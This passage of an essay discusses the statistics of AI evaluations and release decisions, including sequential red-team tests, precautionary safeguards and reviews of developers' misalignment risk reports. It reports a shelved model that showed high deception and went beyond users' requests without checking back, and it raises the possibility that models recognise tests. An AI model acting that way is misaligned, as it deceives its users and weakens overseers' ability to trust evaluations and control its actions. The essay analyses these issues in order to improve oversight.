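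That comparison probably overstates the problem. Schou and Marschner (2013) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Clinical Trials with Early Stopping* that the trials that run to the end are a selected group too, because those with lucky early results were stopped. The average of the rest is therefore somewhat too low. But evaluators usually see even fewer events than the small trials in which Bassler and colleagues found the largest exaggeration.

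Continuing a trial can also prevent a mistake. *Be Skeptical About Unexpected Large Apparent Treatment Effects* (Wheatley and Clayton, 2003) describes a British leukaemia trial in which early results suggested that an extra course of chemotherapy roughly halved deaths. The monitoring committee thought this was too good to be true and let the trial continue. The benefit then disappeared.

### Tests that allow for repeated looks

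An anytime-valid test lets evaluators check the results after every attempt and stop whenever they like. Its guarantee doesn't depend on a prior. One example is the bound that Li and colleagues derived for unknown kinds of failure. A simpler test uses likelihood ratios.

Suppose a red team wants to show that a model's success rate is below 10%, and hopes it is about 2%. After each attempt, the team calculates how many times more probable the results so far are at a 2% rate than at a 10% rate. This score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, and each success divides it by 5. The team may declare the rate below 10% once the score reaches 20.

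Ville's inequality guarantees that if the true rate is 10% or higher, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the team tests forever. If there are no successes, the team needs only a few more tests, 36 failures in a row instead of 29. Each success adds about 19 to the number of failures required, so the team cannot erase a success by restarting the count.

The developer can also use the score in the release rule. For an evaluator choosing between those two rates, the score is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so the developer can release the model once the score reaches L × O. If L or O is controversial, the developer can publish the score and let others apply their own values.

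The team has to fix both rates before it starts, because choosing them afterwards to suit the results would void the guarantee. Kaur recommends registering in advance the kinds of harm, the rates the test should detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria. For a red team, a useful registration would also settle awkward cases, such as how to count a refusal, what counts as a broken tool, and whether a patch restarts the score. These are much easier to agree on before people know which answer would allow the release.

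### How people misjudge samples

Writing down the rule also guards against errors in intuition. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) found that people focus too much on how extreme a result is (its "strength") and too little on how much data supports it (its "weight"). They told students that a coin was biased to land on one side three times in five when spun, without saying which side. They then gave the students various results and asked how confident they were that the coin favoured heads.

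Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 are equally good evidence that a coin favours heads. Both have five more heads than tails, so the likelihood ratio is (3/2)^5, or about 7.6, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 88%. The median student was about 92% confident after five heads in five, but only 60% confident after 19 in 33.

Like five heads in five coin tosses, "0 of 20" is an extreme result from a small sample. Under the Beta(2,8) forecast, it leaves a 20% chance that the solve rate is above 10%. A result of "2 of 200" leaves less than a one-in-a-million chance, even though the two successes prove that the model can solve some of the tasks.

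*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) reports that people in experiments, sports betting and financial markets changed their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. The paper's explanation is that people know which way to change their beliefs but are unsure how far, so they treat every piece of evidence as closer to average strength than it is.

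An evaluator with this habit would update too much on a clean run of 520 prompts when the harm rate is 0.1%, where the likelihood ratio is only 0.77, and too little on 20 failures in a well-tested set-up, where the ratio can be 0.032. Experts may not always follow this pattern, since the biology forecasters gave 92% of the weight to a single trial. Calculating the ratio takes a minute, and evaluators who do it don't need to work out which error they are prone to.

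### Acting without proof of the capability

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which requires stronger protections against theft of the model and its use for weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not established that the model needed these protections, but could no longer clearly rule out the need, as it had done for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and act for its user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, OpenAI treated the system as "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

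Both companies had moved the burden of proof, which the release rule supports when safeguards have fairly minor downsides and the possible harm is very large. The Active Site trial's weak result for novices came later, and its 95% interval included a 2.6-fold benefit, so it doesn't mean these decisions were mistakes.

Adopting safeguards as a precaution inconveniences legitimate biologists. It also gives a company less reason to find out whether the model really has the capability, and outsiders can no longer tell from a "High" classification whether anyone has shown that it does. A developer that classifies a model as a precaution should therefore publish its estimate of the probability that the model is over the threshold.

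### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back with them.

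Testers had seen these behaviours, so OpenAI did not have to infer a hidden ability from a run of failures. Justifying a delay also takes much less evidence than establishing danger. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a developer should hold a model back whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%.

Those public statements did not include how often the model deceived anyone, the number of trials, or what rate of deception would have been acceptable. Without these figures, outsiders can see that OpenAI was willing to accept a delay, but they cannot tell how strict its standard is. They would also need to know whether OpenAI retests the replacement on held-out tests.

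### When reviewers accept the conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic publishes its reasoning in periodic risk reports, and METR has reviewed several sections of them. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

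METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence since the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. In Bayesian terms, the survey had a likelihood ratio close to 1, and most of the support for the conclusion came from other evidence.

In its August report, which covers models up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It bases this on four lines of evidence that each support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of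 the actual training, and an assessment of the models' behaviour.

Combining weaker evidence in this way is legitimate, but the strength of the result depends on how independent the lines of evidence are. Four independent lines that each cut the odds of misalignment threefold would together cut them 81-fold. If models had learned to recognise tests, two of those lines, experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones, could lose their value, and the remaining two would cut the odds only ninefold. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may detect tests more often than it believes.

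In October, METR published its response by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not sure its methods would detect a higher risk. In other words, they doubted that q1 was high enough for the reassuring results to mean much.

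METR's own review was also limited. METR described it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions during Anthropic's review.

An argument that risk is low because models have limited capability holds only until the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

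Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet audit such claims properly. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. If so, a developer that releases a model because it is too weak to do serious harm should set a date for repeating the assessment, and repeat it sooner if better tools or more computing power make the model more capable.
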